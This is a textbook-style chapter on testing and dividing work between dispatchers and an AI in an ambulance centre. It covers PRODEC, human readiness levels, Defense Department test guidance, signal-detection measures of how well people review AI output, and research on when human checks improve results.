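### PRODEC

Boy and colleagues developed PRODEC to find tasks and functions that nobody has thought of yet, whereas timing a check on a mock-up tests a task the designers already know about. The name combines "procedural" and "declarative", the two kinds of scenario the method uses. A procedural scenario describes step by step how experts do the work. A declarative scenario describes the functions and structures the work needs, and which person or machine could supply them.

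*The machine as a partner* describes each function by its role, the context in which it is valid, and its resources. For the function "redirect a vehicle", the role might be to get the nearest suitable crew to the more urgent patient. The context would be any time before the crew reaches its first patient. The resources would include a radio, a current vehicle position and someone who can judge whether the first patient can wait. If one of these is missing, the function will be specified but impossible to perform.

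The method runs in a cycle of seven steps:

1. Experts describe the work, and analysts break it into tasks.
2. From the tasks, analysts derive the functions and structures that people and machines must provide.
3. Developers build a prototype from that description.
4. Real operators use the prototype in a simulation.
5. Analysts compare what the operators actually did with what the task description prescribed.
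6. They revise the task description to include whatever they discovered.
7. They repeat the cycle from the second step until the results are satisfactory.

The comparison in the fifth step is the most useful part of the process. If every dispatcher in a simulated surge phones the crew after accepting a redirection, the design lacks a function, perhaps a confirmation that dispatchers can trust. An interview might not have revealed the calls, because people often leave out what they do without thinking.

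### Three fighter pilots and a virtual assistant

Boy and colleagues applied PRODEC in MOHICAN, a project supported by the French defence procurement agency on a virtual assistant for fighter pilots. The analysts used pilots' accounts of missions to identify three processes that run throughout a flight, such as piloting, and eight temporary ones, such as avoiding threats from the ground. They derived 21 functions from these processes.

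Three pilots then took part in five simulation rounds of about an hour each. They could delegate tactical functions to the assistant by voice or menu. Where the software could not yet perform a function, a person secretly performed it instead, a technique called Wizard of Oz. The team recorded eye movements, heart rate and flight data, and interviewed the pilots. Between rounds, the team made the missions harder and improved the assistant, which went through three versions.

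The first round showed that pilots needed reminders of the safe altitude and heading, so the team added them to the next version. Pilots trusted this version of the assistant and worked well with it while the mission was easy, but their trust fell sharply when the mission became harder and took up more of their attention. The last version included a real-time index of the pilot's workload, which largely matched the pilots' heart rates.

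The missing reminder is a good example of what the method can find. Three experienced pilots may be enough to find such problems, but they are too few to support general conclusions about trust. The missions and the assistant both changed between rounds, and there was no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of any later change came from a better assistant, harder missions or practice. MOHICAN showed that PRODEC is workable, but not that it produces better cockpits than another method would, although *The machine as a partner* describes it as validated in the project.

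The finding about trust still suggests testing the dispatch centre's AI under surge conditions, because trials held only on quiet evenings would not show whether dispatchers would keep using it sensibly in a surge.

### Human readiness levels

Project managers need to know how far such work has progressed, but they usually have a numerical rating only for the technology. Technology readiness levels run from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (a system proven in operation). Human readiness levels, defined in the 2021 American standard ANSI/HFES 400, also run from 1 to 9 and describe how ready a system is for people to use.

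| Levels | Human readiness | Technology readiness |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | The team gathers knowledge about the users, develops concepts for their role and sets human requirements | Engineers progress from a principle to a proof of concept |
| 4–6 | Users try parts of the task, then prototypes in simulation, and finally a mature design in realistic conditions | Engineers test components in the laboratory, then a prototype in a relevant setting |
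| 7–9 | Representative users test the complete system in its operational setting; it wins approval, and the organisation monitors people's performance in use | Engineers demonstrate a prototype in operation, qualify the finished system and prove it in use |

If technology readiness is at level 8 and human readiness is at level 4, the machine works but nobody has shown that its users can work with it. The team can then pay for a late redesign, delay the project, or go ahead and leave users to make up for the faults through extra training and effort. Human readiness should therefore keep up with technology readiness or stay slightly ahead of it.

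If work on the screens runs far ahead of work on the AI, a team may test the screens thoroughly with a person playing the AI, as in parts of MOHICAN. People make different mistakes from a language model, so the users will have practised catching a person's errors rather than the real AI's.

Buyers of finished products can easily overlook a gap between technology readiness and human readiness. An AI that six ambulance services already use may be at level 9 for technology readiness. At a seventh service, where dispatchers have different roles and fewer colleagues at night, its human readiness may be no higher than 4, because the tests elsewhere involved different work. The levels also cover little of management and staffing, for which Boy proposed his organisational readiness scale. They only rank progress, so the step from 4 to 5 may take far more work than the step from 3 to 4.

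### The Pentagon's test guidance

Level 7 calls for a test with representative users, but testers still have to decide what to measure. In May 2024 the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced four frameworks for testing AI, which cover the model itself, its integration with people, its integration with other systems, and its operational use (CDAO, 2024). The second, for HSI, is meant to help testers decide what to consider about people when they write a test strategy.

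The department's February 2025 guidebook has a section on the four frameworks, with a table of recommended actions for various HSI concepts. The section also includes the observe-orient-decide-act loop of the US Air Force strategist John Boyd. A tester at the dispatch centre could use that loop to choose measures. She would check whether dispatchers notice that a vehicle position is old (observe) and whether they understand which district is about to lose its cover (orient). She would also count the wrong proposals they reject (decide) and time how long a corrected order takes to reach the crew (act). She should report the four results separately.

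The HSI framework does not seem to have a direct successor, and CDAO still listed it as a current resource in July 2026. In *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, Jordan and Sparrow (2025) invited contributions to a second version of the February guidebook, and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) followed that September. These publications add to the framework.

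Since December 2024, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) has required testers to evaluate the AI together with the other components and the people who use it. Testers start from the tasks that people and machine are to perform and whatever might prevent success. They then examine, among other things, usability, how often the system performs its tasks correctly, how often it does something unintended, and how quickly it responds. The manual also lists "workload", but defines it as the amount of work the system can handle, so testers need another measure of how hard the dispatcher is working.

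The manual also provides for test data that the developers never see, including cases unlike those in the training data. The dispatch centre could likewise keep a secret set of test calls, including calls about a heatwave and a chemical fire, so that the supplier cannot tune its AI to the test.

The manual contains the department's most definite rules, but it does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), because test procedures for them are not yet mature. It would therefore not cover a language model that reads call notes and ranks patients, even though this kind of AI has advanced fastest since the rules took effect.

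### Measuring workload, awareness and trust

The usual measure of a person's workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the full version, they also compare the six in pairs to show which mattered most, and these choices determine how much each rating counts towards the overall score. Many researchers skip this step and simply average the six ratings.

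An average can hide a problem. If a dispatcher gives ratings of 80, 10, 85, 30, 70 and 55, in that order, the average is 330 ÷ 6 = 55, which looks moderate even though she rated time pressure at 85. The index has no agreed score above which work becomes unsafe, so it is more useful for comparing two designs than for approving one. People also give their ratings afterwards, when they may no longer distinguish five dreadful minutes from the tolerable hour around them. Heart rate and eye movements can be recorded continuously, but they also respond to fear, movement and lighting.

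Mica Endsley developed the best-known test of situation awareness in the 1980s. The experimenter freezes a simulation at a moment the participants cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks questions. Ambulance dispatchers might have to say which ambulances are free, which patient is in most danger, and which district will lack cover in ten minutes. These questions match the three parts of situation awareness, and the experimenter can check the answers against the simulation.

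Such freezes interrupt the work and are impossible during real emergencies. They also measure only what a person remembers. A dispatcher who relies on the wall board may not remember where vehicle 12 is, but could find out in a second. In the distributed cognition view, she and the board form a system that holds this information, yet the test counts her answer as wrong. In another version, the experimenter leaves the displays on and times the answer, which gives her credit for knowing where to look. But answering quickly from the board doesn't prove that she would have noticed the problem without being asked.

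In trust questionnaires, people rate statements such as "The system is reliable." The most widely used one, by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000), has twelve statements. A high score is good only if the AI is reliable enough to justify it. The centre should therefore compare trust with accuracy for each type of call, because dispatchers may trust the AI equally on falls and on chest pain even when it is much less accurate on one of them. A questionnaire at the end of a session would also have missed the sudden loss of trust in MOHICAN.

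People's statements about trust are a poor substitute for observing their behaviour. Testers can observe reliance directly by recording whether the dispatcher follows the AI. The simplest measure, the share of proposals she approves, is nearly useless. If the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, a dispatcher who approves everything without reading it will be too. Testers need to record how often she approves correct proposals and, separately, how often she approves wrong ones.

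### Hit rate, false-override rate and d′

The hit rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer rejects. The false-override rate is the share of right outputs that she rejects. Suppose a dispatcher reviews 1,000 proposals, 50 of them wrong, with these results:

| Proposals | She rejects | She approves |
|---|---|---|
| 50 wrong | 30 | 20 |
| 950 right | 38 | 912 |

Her hit rate is 30 ÷ 50 = 0.60, and her false-override rate is 38 ÷ 950 = 0.04. Although she rejects only 4% of right proposals, 38 of her 68 rejections were mistakes, because right proposals outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1.

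Signal detection theory combines the two rates into a measure of how well she tells right from wrong. It assumes that each proposal gives her some impression of wrongness, and that she rejects those above a personal threshold. The impressions follow one bell-shaped curve for right proposals and another, further along, for wrong ones. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

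d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-override rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Half of the area under the curve lies below 0, so z(0.50) = 0. For this dispatcher, z(0.60) = 0.25 and z(0.04) = −1.75, so d′ = 0.25 + 1.75 = 2.0. If she rejected right and wrong proposals equally often, d′ would be zero.

A colleague who rejects 84 per cent of the wrong proposals and 16 per cent of the right ones also has a d′ of 2.0. He can tell them apart just as well as she can, but is much more willing to overrule the AI. Of the same 1,000 proposals, he would reject 42 of the 50 wrong ones and 152 of the 950 right ones. His employer might prefer him if a wrong assignment can kill and a false override wastes twenty seconds, or prefer her if each override delays an ambulance.

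The distinction helps in choosing a remedy. If d′ is low, dispatchers cannot see the errors and need better information or more knowledge. If d′ is high but they miss many errors, they may need permission to object, or a bonus scheme that doesn't penalise them for objecting. A warning to "be more careful" may only lower their threshold for objecting, so they catch more errors but also reject more good proposals.

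A test with 30 hits out of 50 is too small to measure d′ precisely. The true hit rate could easily lie anywhere between about 0.46 and 0.72, so d′ could be anything from about 1.7 to 2.3 even if the false-override rate is exactly right. A difference of 0.2 between two screens would therefore not show that one is better. If a dispatcher catches every error or none, z is infinite and analysts have to adjust the counts before using the formula. The formula also assumes that both curves have the same width, and it gives a missed cardiac arrest the same weight as a missed sprain.

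Testers can't easily get a larger sample. A dispatcher who reviews 30 proposals an hour needs about 33 hours to review 1,000. If testers put errors in 20 per cent of the proposals, 250 proposals would contain 50 errors and take just over eight hours. But people look harder when errors are common, so the test would probably overstate how well they do in ordinary work, where errors are rare. A sensible compromise is to compare designs in short tests with many errors, then estimate the real hit rate from a few planted errors spread over months of normal shifts.

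Testers must also know which proposals were wrong. This is easy for planted errors, but for real calls reviewers have to judge each case afterwards, and they may disagree about whether vehicle 7 or vehicle 12 was the better choice.

### Acceptance and updates

Before the centre sees any results, it should write down which ones would make it reject the system. Once it has paid for the software and announced an opening date, a hit rate of 0.60 will seem acceptable to people who would have rejected it a year earlier. The acceptance test should cover the whole arrangement, including the actual night staffing, an AI failure, and ordinary dispatchers as well as the enthusiasts who helped design the screen. Someone with the authority to reject the system should also take part.

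Passing the test shows that one version of the AI worked with one group of people. The Department of Defense warns in its February 2025 guidebook that rapid changes in configuration make it harder to generalise from particular tests. This applies even to updates that improve the AI. Suppose the tested version got 50 of 1,000 proposals wrong and dispatchers caught 60 per cent of these errors, so 20 got through. An update then cuts the AI's errors by 40 per cent, to 30, but the remaining errors are subtler. Dispatchers catch only 30 per cent of them, so 21 get through and patients are no safer than before.

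The old hit rate no longer applies, because it depended on both those dispatchers and those errors. An update can also make the dispatchers' experience misleading. If they have learned that the AI ranks chest pain too low, they may keep correcting for this after the supplier has fixed it, and raise some patients too far up the queue.

Under the manual of December 2024, operational testing has to keep pace with the development of the model and continue while the system is in use. The dispatch centre cannot repeat its whole acceptance test every month, but it can match the amount of testing to the change:

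- For a new layout or wording, a few dispatchers repeat the timed tasks.
- For a new threshold for flagging doubtful cases, the centre recalculates its staffing and runs a simulated surge.
- For a new model, the AI first runs in the background on the secret set of calls, and dispatchers then review a sample that includes its new errors.

The contract should oblige the supplier to announce every update in advance, describe what changed and keep the previous version available. This matters especially if the product depends on a language model from another company, which may change the model without consulting the dispatch supplier.

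Testing may soon also have to cover the way engineers produce updates. In INCOSE's *A Decade of AI and Systems Engineering* (2026), an issue of the systems engineers' magazine, Cody and Beling expect a shift by 2030 from systems that contain AI to systems that AI helps to create. AI would draft the requirements, code and tests, so testers would also have to examine where these came from and how stable the process is. The danger for HSI is that if the same model writes the dispatch software and its test scenarios, both may leave out the dispatcher who is on the telephone when a proposal arrives. A test scenario from someone who has worked a night shift helps guard against such omissions.

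A test can also go out of date even if the software doesn't change, as dispatchers become less vigilant, experienced staff leave and the kinds of calls change. Monitoring in use should therefore cover the people as well as the software. The centre could track what share of planted errors dispatchers catch, how often they wrongly override the AI in reviewed calls, how long they spend on each check, and how well they perform on shifts without the AI. If they caught a smaller share of planted errors while the AI stayed the same, the centre would have reason to look at workload and staffing before blaming them.

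### Whether HSI saves money or prevents accidents

The case for spending money on this work rests more on reasoning than on measurement. It is reasonable to expect early changes to cost less than late ones. The Department of Defense calls testing in areas such as HSI and calibrated trust critical for avoiding costly rework, but this is an expectation rather than a measured finding.

The best-known figure is for the US Army's Comanche helicopter, where Booher and Minninger estimated in a 2003 handbook chapter that HSI would avoid about $3.3 billion in costs. The Army cancelled the Comanche in 2004, before it entered service, so nobody could check the estimate against actual operating costs. The Australian early-warning aircraft provides firmer but more modest evidence, since changing its specifications early cost nothing extra.

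The evidence is stronger for some individual elements, such as displays based on the abstraction hierarchy, but it does not show that a project with an HSI plan, a readiness scale and trade-off studies does better than one where a good designer just talks to dispatchers.

Comparing past projects would not settle the matter, because organisations that pay for HSI may also be richer and better managed. A health ministry introducing the same AI at twenty dispatch centres could learn more by randomly choosing ten to receive a full HSI programme, giving the others the supplier's usual training, and comparing response times, false overrides, staff turnover and total costs over two years. Deaths from dispatch errors would probably still be too rare to compare, so the ministry would have to judge safety mainly from planted errors and near misses.

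## Revising the division of work as AI improves

As the dispatch centre's AI improves, dispatchers have fewer wrong proposals to catch and slightly more right ones to reject by mistake. A check that once helped patients can therefore start to harm them, even if the dispatchers work as well as before. The centre needs a way to notice when this happens and a plan for what the dispatchers should do instead.

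### When a human check still improves results

Let p be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, h the reviewer's hit rate and f her false-override rate. Without review, the error rate is p. With review, the wrong outputs she misses remain, and each right output she rejects becomes a new error:

error rate with review = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)f

This is lower than p only if

p·h > (1 − p)·f

A reviewer reduces errors only if she corrects more outputs than she spoils. The dispatcher in the earlier test rejected 60 per cent of wrong proposals and 4 per cent of right ones. When 50 of 1,000 proposals are wrong (p = 5 per cent), she corrects 30 and spoils 38, so her review turns 50 errors into 58. If an update cuts p to 1 per cent and she still rejects 60 per cent of wrong proposals, she corrects 6 of 10. She must then spoil fewer than 6 of the 990 right ones, so the share of right proposals she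 rejects (f) must be below about 0.6 per cent. If f stays at 4 per cent, she spoils about 40, and 10 errors become about 44.

Equivalently, review lowers total errors only if more than half of the overrides correct an AI error. In the example, 30 of the 68 overrides (44 per cent) do. The centre can therefore test whether review helps by judging only the calls on which a dispatcher overrode the AI, without knowing the AI's error rate. It needs several hundred such calls, because with only 68 the true share of corrections could easily be anywhere from 32 to 56 per cent.

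If the test fails, the review can still consider having the dispatcher override only when she is much surer, with her ability to tell right from wrong unchanged (d′ = 2.0). Under the bell-curve model used earlier, the best threshold at p = 5 per cent would lead her to correct about 16 proposals and spoil about 6, leaving 40 errors instead of 50. At p = 1 per cent, even the best threshold only reduces the errors from 10 to about 9.5, and the checking takes more than eight hours.

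These sums treat every override of a wrong proposal as a correction, every override of a right proposal as an error, and all errors as equally serious. They therefore overstate the benefit of review when a dispatcher replaces one unsuitable vehicle with another, and overstate its harm when she replaces a good vehicle with an equally good one. Judging each override by its result avoids both problems.

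Unequal costs change the answer more. If a missed error costs M and a false override costs F, review is worthwhile, before counting the reviewer's time, when p·h·M > (1 − p)·f·F. With h at 60 per cent and f at 4 per cent, this gives:

| AI error rate | Corrected per 1,000 | Spoiled per 1,000 | Review pays if a missed error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 38 | 1.3 false overrides |
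| 1% | 6 | 40 | 6.6 false overrides |
| 0.1% | 0.6 | 40 | 67 false overrides |

The
 centre need not keep the check for every life-threatening call, because a dispatcher who replaces the right vehicle for a cardiac arrest with a slower one does as much harm as the AI would by making the same mistake. The check is more useful when one kind of error is much safer than the other. Moving a patient up the queue unnecessarily may waste an ambulance for half an hour, whereas leaving a patient with a heart attack at the bottom may kill them. The centre could therefore let dispatchers raise a patient's priority on slight suspicion, but ask them to be surer before they lower one or swap a vehicle.

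### Experiments on people and AI together

Researchers speak of complementarity, or synergy, when a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for it in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, which provided 370 effect sizes. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) describe repeating the exercise for generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Both analyses use Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation.

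| People and AI together, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that AI usually helped people, but that the combination usually did worse than the better of the two alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (effect size +0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). One set of experiments tested people on two tasks, with an AI that was 73 per cent accurate on both. People identified birds with 81 per cent accuracy alone and 90 per cent with the AI's help. They detected fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy alone and 69 per cent with help, so they would have done better to accept all the AI's answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a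 task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a dispatcher does under the consent design. The results therefore provide little evidence about other ways of sharing work. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average effect was positive (+0.22) but far from statistically significant. In the 2026 analysis, combinations with some division of labour did significantly better, both against people alone and against the better of people or AI alone. This comparison is exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

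The newer figures need some caution because only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes come with a measurement of the AI alone, so most of the studies cannot show whether the person was needed. AI agents also searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. The pattern does match the 2024 result, which is reassuring because the two sets of studies hardly overlap. However, results varied so much between experiments that no dispatch centre should take −0.35 as a forecast of its own results.

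*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reports counts that allow a direct test of the inequality. In seven clinical studies, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. Each question had two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong one always gave the right one. The following rates are calculated from the counts.

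| Study | p | h | f | Errors per 1,000: AI alone | Errors per 1,000: final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 20% | 66% | 20% | 198 | 227 |
| Heart traces | 30% | 29% | 17% | 300 | 336 |
| Spinal X-rays | 22% | 86% | 11% | 222 | 118 |
| Endoscopy: bleeding risk | 17% | 49% | 16% | 165 | 221 |
| Endoscopy: inflammation | 19% | 39% | 10% | 192 | 197 |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 20% | 63% | 10% | 200 | 158 |
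| Endoscopy: bowel lesions | 27% | 42% | 5% | 271 | 198 |

In four of the seven studies, the clinicians made the AI's results worse. Those who read knee scans did so even though they caught two thirds of the AI's errors, because they also rejected a fifth of its right answers. Those who judged bowel lesions caught fewer errors but improved the results because they seldom rejected a right answer.

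In the four failures, clinicians seem to have been too slow to change their minds rather than too ready to defer to the AI. When their first diagnosis was right and the AI was wrong, they kept it at least 84 per cent of the time. When their first diagnosis was wrong and the AI was right, they still kept it in 59 to 84 per cent of cases. Campagner and colleagues describe the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their own counts fit this explanation poorly. The AI was simulated in five studies, including all four failures, which may have made clinicians behave differently.

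A person's check on an AI should be most useful when she knows something the AI does not. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) puts this into a mathematical model, in which the benefit of AI advice depends on how much it adds to what the person already knows. People in the model also treat the AI's advice as independent of their own knowledge even when both rest on the same evidence. A dispatcher who reads the same call notes as the AI would make this mistake if she took its agreement as confirmation. If she has also heard the caller gasping, she has separate evidence, but this advantage shrinks once the AI can analyse the call audio.

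### Code review and AI research

Software companies have already had to revise who checks what, because AI now writes much of their code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling, within a year, the number of pull requests (proposed code changes, which a colleague normally reviews before they take effect) that each engineer completed.

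Output per developer roughly doubled by April 2026. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, while the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. The company handled the extra reviews mostly by shifting review to AI.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
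| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

As the number of human comments fell, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change also fell slightly. Human reviewers may have been catching few of the faults that force a company to undo a change, or the damage may take longer to appear. He and colleagues could not rule out the second explanation because they had no data on defects, outages or how hard the code had become to maintain. The company's records do not include p, h or f, so nobody can tell which reviews it could safely drop. The study also cannot isolate AI's effect exactly, because the company chose its developers' tools and targets and did not randomly assign a group to work without them.

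A human check is more worthwhile in code review than in dispatch. When a reviewer wrongly objects, the author usually just has to explain the change, so F is small. Reviewers also learn how the code works, which helps when it later fails. The company could keep these benefits with fewer reviews if it chose well which changes to review, and He and colleagues advise organisations to decide in advance which changes may go through without a human reviewer. Reviewers do not yet use AI much to make this choice. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, but only 25 per cent used it to decide which changes deserved their attention.

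The shift is less clear among organisations that develop AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 of them. People typically reviewed a smaller share of pull requests that showed signs of AI authorship than of other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Adjusting for who contributed the code removed the gap, so contributors' habits may explain it better than AI authorship does.

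The largest AI companies also report that AI is taking over research tasks while people set the direction. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI claims to have an automated "research intern" that can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct it and still choose the research priorities. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimates that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Both companies are reporting on themselves, and Anthropic's estimate relies on ratings by its own models. Neither company's figure measures how often a supervisor's correction improved the work.

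### Flexible sharing, adaptive allocation and the cliff edge

Different policies for changing the division of work suit different conditions. One is flexible sharing, the self-organisation described earlier, in which people and AI adjust who does what as events unfold. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* argues that flexible sharing will matter more as AI improves, because people's and machines' abilities will increasingly overlap. What each can contribute also depends on the moment. A dispatcher may generally be better than the AI at choosing vehicles, but worse while she is calming a caller.

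Flexible sharing works best in a chemical fire or another event that no designer foresaw. It is a poor choice for routine calls, where nobody gains from constantly renegotiating who does what and a vague division of work makes errors harder to trace.

Under adaptive allocation, a rule changes the division of work when workload or performance passes a set point. A dispatcher who spends 70 per cent of her time checking the AI's proposals, at 30 seconds each, can check 84 an hour. When proposals arrive faster than that, the AI could start sending vehicles to minor calls by itself, and stop when the rate drops below 60 an hour. The gap between the two numbers prevents the system from switching back and forth every few minutes. The rule could also respond to performance, for example by returning calls about falls to the dispatchers if audits find too many errors in how the AI ranks them.

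This policy works best when demand rises and falls often, the centre can measure it, and the AI is as reliable in a surge as on a quiet night. The last condition may fail because a storm can both increase the number of calls and make them unlike the AI's training data. A rule based on workload alone would then remove the human check when the AI was most likely to make mistakes.

The AI's advice can adapt too. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) proposes software that switches between models that build trust by matching the user's thinking and models that make up for the user's weaknesses. It reports that teams performed best with this switching in both synthetic and real-world experiments. However, a dispatcher would have to know which kind of model was advising her, because agreement from one designed to match her thinking is weak evidence that she is right.

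Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, reject gradual automation for most tasks. Under their "cliff-edge" principle, a person stays in active control of a task until automation can do all of it with perfect reliability and no human fallback. They argue that "anything in between only causes problems for system performance", mainly because people who rely on nearly perfect automation are not ready to take over from it.

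Under this principle, Young and Stanton still accept automation for parts of a task that need little or no conscious thought, such as controlling a car's traction, or that exceed human limits, such as stabilising some fast jets. They want designers to use the same sensors and software to inform people in the meantime. For instance, the system could warn a driver how quickly the gap to the car ahead is closing, instead of controlling the car's speed. The equivalent in the dispatch centre would be to show the shaded map of ambulance cover without having the AI propose a vehicle.

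The argument for the cliff edge is strongest for tasks in which failures are rare and a person would have only seconds to take over. But Kalra and Groves estimate from models that automated vehicles only slightly safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years, and Young and Stanton themselves take this argument against the cliff edge seriously. Better information for drivers might save some of those lives, but nobody has shown that it would save as many. If "perfect reliability" were read strictly, no AI could ever take over dispatch either, although human dispatchers are not perfect.

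The claim that everything in between causes problems is also too strong, because AI helped people on average in both analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues. But those analyses mostly concern decisions rather than sudden takeovers, and the 2026 one does not establish how people's skills change over time, so they do not refute the principle where it is strongest.

| Policy | Where the dispatch centre could use it | Main danger |
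|---|---|---|
| Flexible sharing | Major incidents | Each party assumes that the other has taken a call |
| Adaptive allocation | Minor calls during ordinary surges | The check disappears when the AI is least reliable |
| Cliff edge | Planned transfers between hospitals, which the AI could take over entirely | A long wait for perfection costs lives |

The centre can treat each type of call as a separate task with its own policy, which also fits the tentative evidence in favour of dividing labour. It would be more reasonable for the cliff-edge principle to require a test that an AI could pass instead of perfect reliability. The AI should do better alone than dispatchers do with the best available information, including on the days when it fails.

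### Reasons for a human role that do not depend on accuracy

If the AI passes that test, the case for having a person check each decision becomes much weaker. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that when an AI is more accurate than a person, the person can improve simply by always following it. Ethical and legal considerations aside, it is then unclear why the person should take part at all.

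*Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) gives those considerations a large place in its framework. Gonzalez and colleagues consider how the strengths of people and AI complement each other in reasoning, memory and attention. For memory, an AI might retrieve a similar incident from six years ago, while a dispatcher judges whether it is still relevant. For reasoning, they want people to set goals and limits and approve consequential decisions, while the AI keeps records and checks compliance with policy. They argue that an AI has no values of its own and cannot bear responsibility. The framework combines research from several fields, but they do not test whether teams that follow it do better.

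Some of these reasons would remain even if the AI made no errors on ordinary calls:

| Reason | What people have to do | Whether they must approve each output |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Decide, with public authority, whose need comes first | Usually not |
| Accountability | Answer for the rules and be able to change them | Not if the rules have a named owner |
| Goal-setting | Choose how much delay is acceptable in remote villages | No |
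| Recovery | Run the centre when the AI or the network fails | No, but they need regular practice |

The last column matters because organisations often defend a check on every output by appealing to accountability. If that check raises errors from 50 to 58, the extra errors can harm patients. The centre can usually meet these needs in other ways, by having people set the ranking standard, hear complaints, audit samples and suspend the AI. The public may still insist that a person make a few decisions, such as refusing to send any ambulance. That can be a legitimate choice even if it adds errors, but someone should estimate how many it adds and defend that number openly.

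Recovery is a partial exception, since it becomes less important as failures become rarer and less harmful. Accuracy on ordinary calls is poor evidence that failures have become so, because even the most accurate ranking model is useless when the network is down. Keeping people able to recover also lowers performance more as the AI improves, because they have to practise on calls that the AI might have handled slightly better.

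Accuracy can also be a reason to keep people involved, even when the AI does better on average. Vaccaro and colleagues note that a person may be worth including if she reduces rare but extremely damaging errors. The centre should check that she catches those errors, not just many small ones.

### Events that should trigger a new division

A division of work can become unsuitable without any change to the software. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, describe a programmer who relies on an AI assistant, becomes cautious after it makes mistakes, and relaxes again once it has been reliable for a while. They therefore want designers to judge a person and an AI by their history of working together rather than by single answers. A dispatcher's hit rate and false-override rate may change in the same way, so a yearly review of the division could come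 too late.

The centre could agree on triggers in advance. The limits below are examples.

| Event | What the centre does |
|---|---|
| Fewer than half of the overrides for one type of call improve the result, and errors in both directions cost about the same | It tells dispatchers what they wrongly rejected and tries a stricter threshold; if that fails, it drops the check for those calls |
| The AI gains new information, such as the sound of the call | It works out what dispatchers still know that the AI does not, and moves their checks there |
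| Checking takes more than 70 per cent of dispatchers' time for a week | It adds staff or openly drops the least useful checks, so that tired people don't choose which to skip |
| An audit finds more AI errors in one type of call | It returns those calls to dispatchers until the supplier has corrected the problem |
| Dispatchers fail a practice shift without the AI | It gives them more routine calls by hand until they pass |
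| A patient comes to serious harm, or nearly does | The supervisor suspends the AI for that type of call while the centre investigates |

Once the AI handles a type of call alone, the centre has no overrides to judge, so it has to audit a random sample of those calls. It needs about 300 audited calls without an error to be 95 per cent confident that the AI's error rate is below 1 per cent. If it audits only 50 and finds no errors, the rate could still be almost 6 per cent.

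Giving work to the AI is also easier than taking it back. The centre can remove a check overnight, but dispatchers who have not ranked chest pain calls for a year may need weeks of practice before they can do it safely again. So the centre should hand over one type of call at a time, and it should not cut any posts until the AI has performed well through at least one bad winter.
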